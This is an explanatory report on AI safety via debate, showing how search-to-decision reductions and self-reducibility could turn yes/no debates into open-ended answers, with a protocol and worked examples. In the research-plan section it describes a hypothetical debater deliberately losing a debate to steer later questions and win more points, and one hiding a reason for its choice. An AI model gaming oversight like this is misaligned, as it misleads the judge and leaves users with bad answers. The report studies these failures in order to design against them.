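# Reducing open-ended answers to sequences of yes/no debates through self-reducibility

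## Yes/no debates and open-ended questions

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, who is a person or a weaker model with limited time and skill, decides which one won. Three researchers at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2018 as a training method. The judge's decision becomes the reward, and the hope is that the systems learn to give true answers because an opponent is ready to expose false ones. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to systems whose work is beyond the abilities of the people grading it.

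Debate has an unusually strong mathematical theory for an AI safety proposal, but that theory concerns yes/no questions. Most of what people want from an AI system is open-ended, such as a plan, a contract or a working program. An old technique from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how hard problems are, finds such an answer through a series of yes/no questions, each of which fixes one more piece. This report is about what happens when debates are used to answer those questions.

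### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

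A human judge needs instructions in ordinary language, for instance to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Both debaters choose what to argue, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can state its answer without a debate.

The paper's running example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Many considerations never come up, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A full justification for one destination would be a tree of every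 point and every possible reply, which is far too large for anyone to read. The debate follows a single path down this tree, and that path is informative because each debater has an incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point. If Alice tries to switch to Hawaii halfway through, she loses the debate because she has admitted that Alaska lost.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be settled for each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and that training debaters towards their best strategies will therefore push them towards honesty.

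Their own evidence was a toy experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were picked at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar, who both saw the whole picture, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of pictures. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the figure fell to 74.4%. The result is encouraging but narrow, because these debaters only saw more than the judge, whereas the systems that debate is meant for would reason better than the judge.

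### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

The theory replaces the human judge with an algorithm and describes which questions the algorithm can settle alone and which it can settle with help from debaters.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input n symbols long. Complexity theorists consider such algorithms feasible, and they call the class of problems these algorithms solve P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the standard with two methods. Euclid's algorithm, which checks whether two numbers share a factor, needs at most about five steps per decimal digit. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by trying every smaller number, takes time proportional to the number itself, so each extra digit multiplies the work by ten.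 This exponential growth makes trial division infeasible for a 400-digit number.

NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some selection from a list of large numbers adds up to exactly a given target. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, but anyone who has the right selection can prove the answer by showing it, and checking it only requires addition. An object that proves a "yes" in this way is called a witness. A "no" need not have a comparable proof.

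PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can reuse the same memory to check exponentially many candidate witnesses one after another, so NP lies inside PSPACE. PSPACE also contains the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the game has a limit on its number of turns.

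Theorists expect P, NP and PSPACE to be three different classes, but according to the 2021 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, nobody had proved even that P differs from PSPACE. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, when Anthropic published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI model Claude, of Valiant's conjecture. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the conjecture as the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP.

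### What a perfect debate can decide

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs a one-bit verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. With no debaters, H receives only the question q and can solve problems in P. With one debater, Alice, who may present any witness x, H can solve problems in NP, because the answer is yes exactly when some x makes H(q, x) = 1.

Now add Bob, who sees x and replies with some y, trying to get a no. Alice can be sure of winning if and only if

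∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, there is an x such that for all y the judge accepts. If such an x exists, Alice plays it and no reply can hurt her. If none exists, then for whatever x she plays there is a y that defeats it, and a perfect Bob finds that y. Either way the verdict matches the truth of the formula, although the judge has looked at one x and one y out of exponentially many.

Each further move adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula, and the class of problems grows with it:

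| Moves before the verdict | Condition for "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The last row is the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind, which can be read as a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of such contests to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, who used different terminology.

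Counting primes shows how debate lets a weak judge settle questions far beyond what it could compute alone. The method comes from the 2018 paper, with small numbers used here for illustration. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also give counts for the numbers below 500 and for those from 500 up, and her two counts must add up to 169. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false, and Bob points to a false one. She splits that range in the same way, Bob again points to a half with a false count, and after about ten rounds her false claim is about a single number. The judge only needs to check the sums and test whether that one number is prime. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the debate takes about n rounds, while a direct count would have to check 2ⁿ numbers.

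Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, the models' capability and developers' ability to train them set the limit on what debate can achieve, and the judge's weakness need not lower it. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a limited judge who never makes a mistake. Later protocols require less of the debaters. In the first of these, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

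### From a verdict to a document

The game allows any sentence as an answer, and Irving and colleagues sketch extensions to long documents and sequences of actions. The theorem, however, covers only the case where H outputs one bit, and it guarantees that this bit matches whether the formula is true. The statements x and y are moves in the contest and serve only to determine that bit.

Later theory has mostly kept this format. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restates the PSPACE result for functions that map a string of n bits to a single bit. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and the honest one must always be able to force the right outcome. In the 2025 prover-estimator debate protocol, the first debater also starts by claiming a single bit.

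In the holiday example, let x be a destination and y a rival, and let the judge accept when x is at least as good as y. The two-move formula then means "there is a destination at least as good as every other", which is true of any finite list that the judge can rank consistently. The verdict is therefore certain to be yes before the debate starts, and it doesn't help the traveller, who wanted to know x.

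In this small case the traveller gets x anyway, because Alice can win only by naming a destination that no rival beats. This works smoothly because each answer is a single word, so the judge can compare two answers in full. The judge cannot take in a longer answer, such as a research plan, at a glance, and a small part of it can spoil the whole. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that trains a system through debate and then uses it for the company's own research, on tasks such as deciding how a computer-using agent should store its context. They expect each task to represent 5 to 15 days of human labour, and the system to return something like a research paper. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) took the drafting of laws and contracts as their motivating case, and pointed out that misplaced commas in such documents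 have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, gives complexity theory's exact definitions of the two kinds of request. A decision problem has a yes or no answer. Formally, it is a set S of inputs, and a solver must output 1 on every input in S and 0 on every other input. A search problem asks for an object that meets a condition. Formally, it is a relation R between inputs and solutions, where R(x) is the set of all valid solutions for the input x. (Here x no longer stands for a debater's move.) If R(x) has any members, the solver must output one of them, no matter which. If R(x) is empty, the solver must report that there is no solution.

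Some search problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, have exactly one solution for each input, but a request for a research plan would have many. The input x would be the request together with its budget and deadline, and R(x) would be the set of all acceptable plans. Some of these plans would differ by a word and others in their whole approach. Defining R(x) this way assumes that there is a fact about which plans are acceptable, an assumption that is easier to make for sorted lists than for plans.

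Every search problem has a companion decision problem, which is to determine whether a given input has a valid solution. Anyone who can solve the search problem can also solve the decision problem by checking whether the solver returns a solution or reports failure. Whether the reverse holds is less obvious, because a reliable "yes" to "Is there an acceptable plan within this budget?" doesn't provide a plan. Goldreich remarks that people look for solutions more often than they wonder whether solutions exist, and that most textbooks concentrate on decision problems mainly because search problems are more cumbersome to write about.

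Debate theorists have adopted that convention and the usual remedy for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define their problems as yes/no questions and add that the definition extends to search problems "by classical search-to-decision reductions", which find an object by asking yes/no questions about it. They call this step usual, and it is in ordinary complexity theory, where the yes/no answers come from an idealised source that is never wrong and replies in a single step. A debate, however, takes up a judge's time and can end in the wrong verdict, and the two debaters choose what to argue. So the question is whether people can use a debate procedure that is right about yes/no questions to produce a free-form answer, and what resources and assumptions they would need.

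## How finding an answer reduces to yes/no questions

The classical reduction builds an answer piece by piece from left to right, asking at each step whether any acceptable answer begins with the pieces chosen so far. In complexity theory, the pieces are usually bits, and the replies come from an oracle, an idealised source that answers one fixed kind of question. The logic of the reduction is easier to see with an oracle in place of the debates.

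### The prefix algorithm

Take a search problem R and an input x, and let R(x, y) mean that the string y is a valid answer to x. Suppose that all valid answers to x have the same length, m bits, where m may grow with the length of x. (Padding brings shorter answers up to this length.) A prefix question adds a string z of at most m bits and asks:

Is there a y such that R(x, y) holds and y begins with z?

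Balcázar (1989), in *Self-reducibility structures and solutions of NP problems*, gathers all the pairs (x, z) for which the reply is "yes" into a single set, the prefix set. Anyone with an oracle for this set can find a valid answer as follows:

1. Start with z empty and ask the prefix question. This amounts to asking whether x has any valid answer. If the reply is no, report that there is none and stop.
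2. Ask whether some valid answer begins with z followed by 0. If yes, append 0 to z. If no, append 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until z has m bits, then output z.

The algorithm works because, after a "yes" in step 1, some valid answer always begins with z. This is true at the start because a valid answer exists and every string begins with the empty string. Now suppose it is true for some z with fewer than m bits. A valid answer that begins with z must continue with 0 or 1. If the oracle replies "yes" in step 2, some valid answer begins with z0, and the algorithm appends 0. If the oracle replies "no", no valid answer begins with z0, so some valid answer must begin with z1, and the algorithm doesn't have to ask about 1. Once z has m bits, the only m-bit string that begins with z is z itself, so z is valid.

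The algorithm uses one question at the start and one for each of the answer's m bits, so m + 1 correct verdicts are enough. A 100-bit answer takes 101 questions, although there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length.

The algorithm tries 0 first, so it always finds the first valid answer in dictionary order. *Average-Case Complexity* describes the procedure as a binary search for the smallest witness.

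### A worked example

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula that combines true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Such a setting is a witness. Consider this formula with three variables:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, an answer is a string of three bits. The algorithm reaches one in four questions:

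| Can the formula be true… | What remains of the formula | Verdict | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| at all? | all of it | yes | (empty) |
| with x₁ = 0? | x₂ and (not x₂ or not x₃) | yes | 0 |
| with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0? | false, because the first bracket fails | no | 01 |
| with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0? | true | yes | 010 |

The formula has one other solution, 101, which differs from 010 in every bit. The program in *Search and Optimization Problems* (2015), a set of University of Toronto course notes, tries 1 before 0, so it would have found 101.

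Asking about each variable separately can produce correct verdicts that don't combine into a solution. The formula has a solution with x₁ = 0 (010), one with x₂ = 0 (101) and one with x₃ = 0 (010 again), so the correct verdict on each question is yes. But these verdicts come from different solutions, and combining them gives 000, which makes the first bracket false. A prefix question avoids this problem by including all the pieces fixed so far, so nobody can ask it until the earlier verdicts are in.

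This waiting also matters in complexity theory. In *Are search and decision problems computationally equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) found that search and decision problems are equivalent for sequential computation in polynomially many steps, but that the answer is less clear for fast parallel computation. They observed that many algorithms reputed to be inherently sequential contain this same step-by-step process.

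### Self-reducibility

Every question in the table is a question about whether some formula is satisfiable, and each time a variable receives a value, the formula that remains has one variable fewer. Hemaspaandra (2019), in *The Power of Self-Reducibility*, states the general fact:

F(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) is satisfiable if and only if F(true, x₂, …, xₖ) is satisfiable or F(false, x₂, …, xₖ) is satisfiable.

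An oracle that only decides SAT can also answer every prefix question about SAT. To learn whether a solution of F begins with 01, one can substitute 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ in F and ask the oracle whether the resulting smaller formula is satisfiable. A problem is self-reducible if an algorithm can solve any instance by asking the same question about smaller instances.

Balcázar's formal definition requires an ordering of the instances that can be checked in polynomial time and in which every descending chain has at most polynomially many steps. A "smaller" instance can therefore be longer, within a polynomial limit. This is useful for prefix questions, where (x, 01) is longer than (x, 0) but counts as smaller because it is closer to a finished answer. With this ordering, the prefix set of any relation R that can be checked in polynomial time is self-reducible, because an unfinished z begins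 a valid answer exactly when z0 or z1 does, and a finished z needs only a check of R.

Many writers, including Hadzilacos (2025) in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, use "self-reducible" for a different property, that search reduces to decision. This means an algorithm can find a solution by using answers to the original yes/no question about some inputs, which need not be smaller than the starting input or resemble it.

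In graph isomorphism, the original question is whether the nodes of two networks can be matched so that every link in one corresponds to a link in the other. A prefix question fixes partners for a few nodes and is about whether the remaining nodes can still be matched, so its input includes a partial matching as well as the two networks. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) restates the known result that each question can be translated into the other in polynomial time. An oracle for the original question can therefore answer the prefix questions that guide the search.

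A series of debates needs less than either property. It only needs some way of deciding the prefix questions, whether or not they are related to the original question. For example, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a whole number has factors other than 1 and itself, but Hadzilacos noted in 2025 that nobody knew how to find the factors that quickly, and much of cryptography relies on this being infeasible. A "yes" to the original question therefore does little to help find a factor. Asking "Does this number have such a factor beginning with these bits?" would help much more, because the prefix algorithm would turn the verdicts into a factor. The people who run a debate can choose its question, so they can ask this one directly.

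The same structure also works with a helper who can only compare. Given any two formulas, the helper picks one, and the pick is satisfiable whenever at least one of the two is. Hemaspaandra's first exercise is to prove a theorem of Alan Selman's from the late 1970s, that SAT is in P if a polynomial-time algorithm can make these picks. The solution is to set x₁ to false in one copy of the formula and to true in another, keep the copy the helper picks, and go on to x₂. If the original formula is satisfiable, every pick is too. After k picks all k variables have values, and evaluating the formula shows whether those values satisfy it. A judge who can reliably say which of two continuations is more promising could play this role, but the theorem requires a helper who never picks a dead end over a continuation that leads to a solution.

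### Why the reduction works for every NP-complete problem

SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that, for every problem in NP, a polynomial-time algorithm translates each of its questions into a SAT question with the same yes/no answer. Hadzilacos lists several other NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether a round trip through a set of cities can cost at most a given amount.

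Search reduces to decision for all of them. Let A be an NP-complete problem, and let R be the relation between its inputs and their witnesses, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The proof has three steps:

1. The prefix question for R is in NP. If a valid answer begins with z, that answer is itself a witness for the "yes": an algorithm checks that R(x, y) holds and that y begins with z.
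2. A is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm translates any pair (x, z) into an input x′ of A, and the reply about x′ is the reply to the prefix question.
3. The prefix algorithm can now run with an oracle for A. It translates each question before asking it, and after m + 1 questions it has a witness for x.

The translated input x′ may be much larger than x and look nothing like it, so the proof doesn't establish that A is self-reducible in the strict sense. Balcázar wrote in 1989 that nobody knew whether all NP-complete problems are. The proof also doesn't cover NP problems that aren't NP-complete. *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1991) constructs one for which, under a plausible assumption, the reduction fails.

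Balcázar also discusses oracles that may give wrong replies. If the oracle replies that x has a valid answer, the algorithm can use further replies to construct a candidate and check it against R. A candidate that passes is valid even if some of the replies were wrong, so no series of replies can make the algorithm accept an answer when x has none. A false "no" at the start, however, ends the search with nothing to check.

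These ideas date from the 1970s. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* traces self-reducibility to Trakhtenbrot's 1970 work in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do with no limit on time. Hemaspaandra credits its use in complexity theory to Schnorr and to a 1979 report by Meyer and Paterson. Balcázar adopts the general definition from that report.

Schnorr (1976), in *Optimal Algorithms for Self-Reducible Problems*, was interested in how the difficulty of finding a solution compares with that of deciding whether one exists. Levin had shown in 1973 that some algorithm for finding solutions to satisfiable formulas is optimal, up to a polynomial factor in running time. Chen, Flum and Müller report in *Hard instances of algorithms and proof systems* that Schnorr, and later Verbitzky, extended this result to decision algorithms. On any satisfiable formula, a decision algorithm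 built from Levin's takes at most polynomially longer than any other decision algorithm takes on its slowest satisfiable formula of the same length or shorter. Self-reducibility makes this plausible. Any fast decision algorithm for SAT yields a fast way of finding solutions, because the search runs it only on formulas no longer than the original.

Balcázar attributes the prefix-searching technique to Valiant's *Relative complexity of checking and evaluating* (1976). In the same year, Borodin and Demers used it in a Cornell technical report to prove the theorem for all NP-complete problems. Schnorr's results had covered only problems with a suitable internal structure, and Borodin and Demers made it unnecessary to find that structure for each problem. They never formally published the report, but Balcázar's article gives the proof. By 1991, Bellare and Goldwasser counted the reduction for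 SAT and other NP-complete problems "among the most well known facts in the theory of computation".

### From one-bit verdicts to long answers

The proof for NP-complete problems requires that R can be checked in polynomial time. Debate is meant for answers that are harder to check, so the argument needs a weaker assumption. Suppose that checking R(x, y) is in PSPACE and that m is polynomial in the length of x. Then the prefix question is also in PSPACE, by the same argument that shows NP is contained in PSPACE. An algorithm can run the checker on every m-bit string that begins with z, one at a time, storing only the current string and the working of the current check.

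The debate theorem of Irving and colleagues now applies. The prefix questions for R all belong to one decision problem, so the same judge can rule on each one. After m + 1 debates, the prefix algorithm either produces a valid answer or correctly reports that none exists. The theorem's guarantee for single-bit verdicts therefore extends to any output of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial memory.

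In Go, for example, let x be a position in a game with a limit on its number of turns, and let R(x, y) mean that the player to move can force a win by playing y. A novice who sees a winning move cannot tell that it wins. A standard board has 361 points, so 9 bits are enough to name any move, including a pass. Ten debates with perfect players, each ending in a yes or no verdict, would find a winning move if there is one.

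Debating the prefix question takes at most one more move than debating R(x, y) for a known y. Written as an alternating formula, the prefix question is the formula for R with "there is a y beginning with z" in front. This addition merges with the first move if the formula for R already starts with "there is", and adds a move if it starts with "for all".

The limit on length rules out some answers, such as a complete strategy for Go. The strategy would list a reply to every position that could arise, and writing it down bit by bit would take exponentially many debates. Asking for a single move avoids this. Irving and colleagues similarly propose one debate per action for systems that act in the world, such as robots, which can only work out each action after taking the previous one.

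Each question in a self-reducible problem leads to smaller questions, forming a tree that may be exponentially large but is only polynomially deep. An algorithm can explore this tree one branch at a time and reuse its memory, so every self-reducible problem is in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues list recursion over such trees as one example of what debate can decide.

Like the original guarantee, the extended one has the weakness of assuming optimal play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most earlier theory analyses the game for a known judge and leaves out training. A debater with the right answer may have a winning strategy without being able to learn it. They also doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone of PSPACE-hard ones. They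 think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the instances that occur in practice.

They motivate their own model with a function that takes the state of the world and returns the desired action, but their formal setup still allows only the labels 0 and 1. Prefix questions would let an action fit this format, with the state and the pieces fixed so far as the input and the verdict as the label. But the debaters would then have to learn a harder task. To defend a correct "no", they must be able to show that every possible continuation fails, whereas to criticise a finished proposal they only have to find what is wrong with that proposal.

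### Finding the best answer

Many requests are for the best answer rather than any acceptable one. If every answer has a whole-number value, such as a cost, the reduction first finds the best value among all answers, then uses prefix questions to find an answer with that value.

In the travelling salesman problem, the aim is to find the cheapest tour. If there are 20 cities and each leg costs a whole number of dollars, at most 1,000, then a tour costs between 0 and 20,000 dollars. The first question is whether some tour costs at most 10,000 dollars, and the answer shows which half of the range contains the minimum. Each further question halves the range again, and after at most 15 questions only one value is left. Hadzilacos explains that trying the costs one by one would be a mistake, because each extra digit in the costs multiplies the number of possible totals by ten, so the number of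 questions would grow exponentially with the length of the input.

Let c be the minimum cost, and let R(x, y) now mean that y is a tour costing at most c. The first 15 questions have already established that such a tour exists, so the second stage can start with the prefix questions, which take the form "Is there a tour costing at most c that begins with these cities?" Five bits are enough to identify any of 20 cities, so the list of cities takes 100 bits and the second stage takes 100 questions. No tour costs less than c, so the tour it finds is optimal. The two stages together take at most 115 questions to choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours.

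More generally, if values range from 0 to V, the search takes at most

1 + ⌈log₂(V + 1)⌉ + m

questions: one to learn whether there is any answer, a logarithmic number to find the best value (the brackets mean rounding up), and one for each bit. Balcázar proved that for every NP-complete minimisation problem an oracle for the problem's own yes/no question is enough to carry out both stages in polynomial time.

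The pieces of an answer can also be something other than bits in a string. The University of Toronto notes treat the clique problem, which amounts to finding the largest group of people on a list who all know one another. The first stage is to ask whether there is such a group of size 1, of size 2, and so on up to n, the number of people on the list. Trying the sizes in turn is practical because there are only n of them. Let k be the largest size that gets a "yes". The second stage is to go through the list and ask, for each person, whether a group of size k would remain without them. If so, that person comes off the list. The list always contains a group of size k, and at the end it contains nobody else, since anyone outside the group would have come off. The search takes 2n questions, all of them ordinary clique questions about the original list or a shorter one.

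Both of these examples need a number for each answer. When the judge can only compare two answers, as in the holiday debate, R(x, y) can mean that y is at least as good as every rival. The traveller can find such a destination by asking whether there is one whose name begins with A, then asking further questions until the name is spelled out. Asking only whether one exists wouldn't narrow the choice.

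If comparing two answers takes polynomial time, this prefix question has the form "there is a y such that for all rivals y′", which places it in Σ₂P. Complexity theorists find the best value first, which keeps every question in NP, where an oracle for an NP-complete problem can answer it. Debate can skip that stage, since both kinds of question are in PSPACE and the judge would need only one more move from the debaters. Debate still needs comparisons that don't form cycles. If the judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska, and these are the only choices, then no destination is at least as good as every other, so the algorithm stops after its first question and reports that there is no answer.

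## Building an answer through a series of debates

With an oracle, the prefix algorithm needs only a list of questions. If debates replace the oracle, it also needs two debaters, a judge with limited knowledge, and a rule for turning each verdict into the next question. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a protocol that builds an answer through prefix debates, or a trial of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) mention the reduction in one sentence but do not work it out. The protocol described here therefore combines the prefix algorithm with rules proposed for single debates. It gives an acceptable answer if every verdict is right. One objection is that the first debate may already produce a complete answer, which would make the later debates unnecessary.

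### A protocol for prefix debates

Before the first debate, the person making the request writes down what would make an answer acceptable, splits the answer into pieces and lists the options for each piece. A piece with more than two options takes several yes/no questions. The debates then run as follows:

1. The opening question is whether any acceptable answer exists. After a "no", the process stops and reports that there is none.
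2. Each later question is whether some acceptable answer begins with the pieces fixed so far, followed by the first of the two alternatives that come next.
3. Both debaters see the question, and each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to argue for yes or for no.
4. If they choose differently, the debater arguing for yes names a complete answer that fits the question. The other tries to show that this answer is unacceptable. They take turns until one resigns or they reach the limit on statements.
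5. The judge reads the question and this one debate, and gives a verdict.
6. A "yes" fixes the first alternative and a "no" fixes the second.
7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until no piece is left open.

Neither debater picks the next question, because it follows mechanically from the verdict and the list of options.

The choice of sides in step 3 comes from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), which defines a debate game where both debaters pick an answer at the same time. The designer may restrict the answers to yes and no. The winner's answer becomes the outcome, so if both debaters pick the same answer, the judge has nothing to decide. As in the game of Irving and colleagues, nobody has to defend a falsehood, whereas with fixed sides one debater would have to argue for the wrong verdict every time.

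The judge learns about earlier verdicts only through the wording of the question. If the earlier debates settled on using published trials, the next question is about plans that use published trials, and the judge takes that choice as given. The judge doesn't need the text of the earlier debates because a prefix question makes sense on its own. In *Writeup*, a 2020 report on experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues did give judges the text of all earlier rounds. Those rounds belonged to a single debate that focused on one claim after another, so the claims in the last round might have made no sense without the earlier text.

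Hiding the earlier verdicts from the judge can also stop one mistake from leading to another. Together, those verdicts imply that at least one acceptable answer begins with the pieces fixed so far, so a judge who knew them could infer that if one alternative looks bad, the other must be good. That inference is valid if all the earlier verdicts were right. If one was wrong, there may be no acceptable answer under either alternative, and the judge would be approving one of them because of the earlier mistake.

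Some questions will be too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. The prefix algorithm can't continue from a verdict of "unknown", but the next debate can be about whether the second alternative leads to an acceptable answer. A "yes" is enough to continue, since the algorithm needs only one such alternative. If that question is also too hard, the process has to stop with an unfinished answer.

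### Choosing among 64 research plans

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) use the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Suppose the researcher has four months and must make three decisions, each with four options. The options and the facts in the debates below are invented for illustration.

| Decision | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
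| Source of data | new randomised trial | new survey | published trials | university records |
| Measure of learning | memory test | reading test | final exam marks | grade average |
| Minimum period of caffeine use | one day | one week | six weeks | one year |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 plans. Two bits identify each option, so six bits identify a plan. Because of the order of the options, the first bit of each pair separates new data from existing data, tests run by the researcher from results recorded by the university, and short periods from long ones.

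Suppose that three of the 64 plans are acceptable:

- published trials, final exam marks, six weeks (101010)
- published trials, grade average, six weeks (101110)
- university records, final exam marks, one year (111011)

After an opening "yes", six debates with correct verdicts lead to the first of these:

| Is there an acceptable plan that… | Plans covered | Verdict | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
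| uses new data? | 32 | no | 1 |
| uses published trials? | 16 | yes | 10 |
| also uses the researcher's own test? | 8 | no | 101 |
| uses final exam marks instead? | 4 | yes | 1010 |
| also covers a day or a week of caffeine use? | 2 | no | 10101 |
| covers six weeks instead? | 1 | yes | 101010 |

In the debate about new data, the debater arguing for yes has to name a plan. It proposes a randomised trial with final exam marks and six weeks of caffeine use. The opponent points out that the university's ethics committee takes ten weeks to approve a trial. Together with the six weeks of caffeine use, this leaves about one week of the four months to recruit students and analyse the results. The first debater has no good reply, and the judge's verdict is no.

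This verdict covers 32 plans, but the debaters discussed only one of them. The judge relies on the first debater's incentive to name the strongest plan available. If a better plan with new data existed and the debater didn't think of it, the verdict would be wrong even though everything the opponent said was true. The last question in the table, however, covers a single complete plan, so the debate is only about whether that plan is acceptable.

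The six debates are enough if the researcher already knows that an acceptable plan exists. Otherwise, the researcher also needs either the opening debate or a check of the finished plan. If no plan were acceptable, six correct verdicts of "no" would still produce a plan (university records, grade average and one year), even though nobody had defended it.

The example also shows why fixed sides could do harm when the debaters earn points over a whole series. Suppose one debater always argues for yes and the other always for no, and each verdict won earns one point. The correct verdicts in the table split the points three to three. But if the debater arguing for no deliberately loses the first debate, the series moves on to plans with new data. None of these plans are acceptable, so "no" is the right verdict on all five remaining questions, and that debater wins by five points to one. The researcher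 ends up with a year-long survey that has to finish in four months. The debater arguing for yes can foresee this, so it also wants to lose the first debate.

Irving and colleagues note that debaters could carry information from one debate to the next, and argue that this leaves optimal play unchanged because the games are zero-sum. Their argument is about independent games, whereas here each verdict determines the next question. In theory, letting the debaters choose their sides removes this problem, because both then have the same options in every debate and, under optimal play, neither can expect to gain from reaching one question rather than another. Another solution is to reward the debaters for each debate separately, with no credit for later ones.

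### The witness objection

In the first debate, the debater arguing for yes names a complete plan. If the judge correctly finds that plan acceptable, the researcher has what they asked for and can stop there.

Suppose that the plan is the one with university records, final exam marks and one year of caffeine use. The six further debates discard it and arrive at published trials, final exam marks and six weeks. Both plans are acceptable. The second has no advantage over the first, except that its options come earlier in the lists. The researcher has sat through six debates to exchange one good plan for another. (The exchange might be worth something if the debater had a hidden reason for its choice among acceptable plans, a risk that *Unexploitable search* describes.)

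The objection assumes that proving a "yes" means showing a complete answer. That is the natural way to prove it, but a debater can also count the acceptable plans, using Irving and colleagues' method for counting primes. One debater, Alice, claims that there are three, none with new data and three with existing data. Her opponent, Bob, disputes one of these counts, Alice splits that group of plans in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this until they reach a single plan. If Bob disputes the count for new data, they end at a plan that Alice correctly called unacceptable. The judge then rightly concludes that acceptable plans exist without having seen one.

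This escape has little value, though, because the rules can require Alice to name a complete answer. If she knows the right verdict on every prefix question, she can run the prefix algorithm privately before the first debate. For an m-bit answer, this takes m + 1 times as much work as answering a single question, which theorists consider acceptable.

Asking about only one decision in each debate does not necessarily make the debates easier to judge, because the correct verdict still depends on all the decisions. For example, whether the researcher should collect new data depends on what they would measure and for how long. The last debate is also about a complete plan, so a judge who cannot handle complete plans cannot finish the series.

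Judging the series may even be harder than judging a single debate, since the judge has to be reliable on both broad and narrow questions. *Approximate sampling from decoded quantum interferometry via Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (2026) describes a similar problem outside debate. A decision procedure based on decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimisation, breaks down on small instances. These instances remain once most of the answer is fixed, so the standard reduction cannot complete its last few steps. People might have the opposite weakness, and judge a concrete plan well but a broad claim about 32 plans badly.

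### Debating the whole answer at once

The alternative is to debate the whole answer at once, as in the debate over Alaska and Bali. Alice proposes one of the 64 plans, Bob attacks it or names a better one, and this single debate replaces six or seven yes/no debates.

Debates can handle answers that are too long for the judge to read in full. For a request such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, Irving and colleagues have each debater commit to a full response at the start and reveal only small parts of it during the debate, so the judge never reads the rest. They argue that this also helps with safety, because if one debater writes a response that would have bad consequences, the other can warn the judge while most of it is still hidden.

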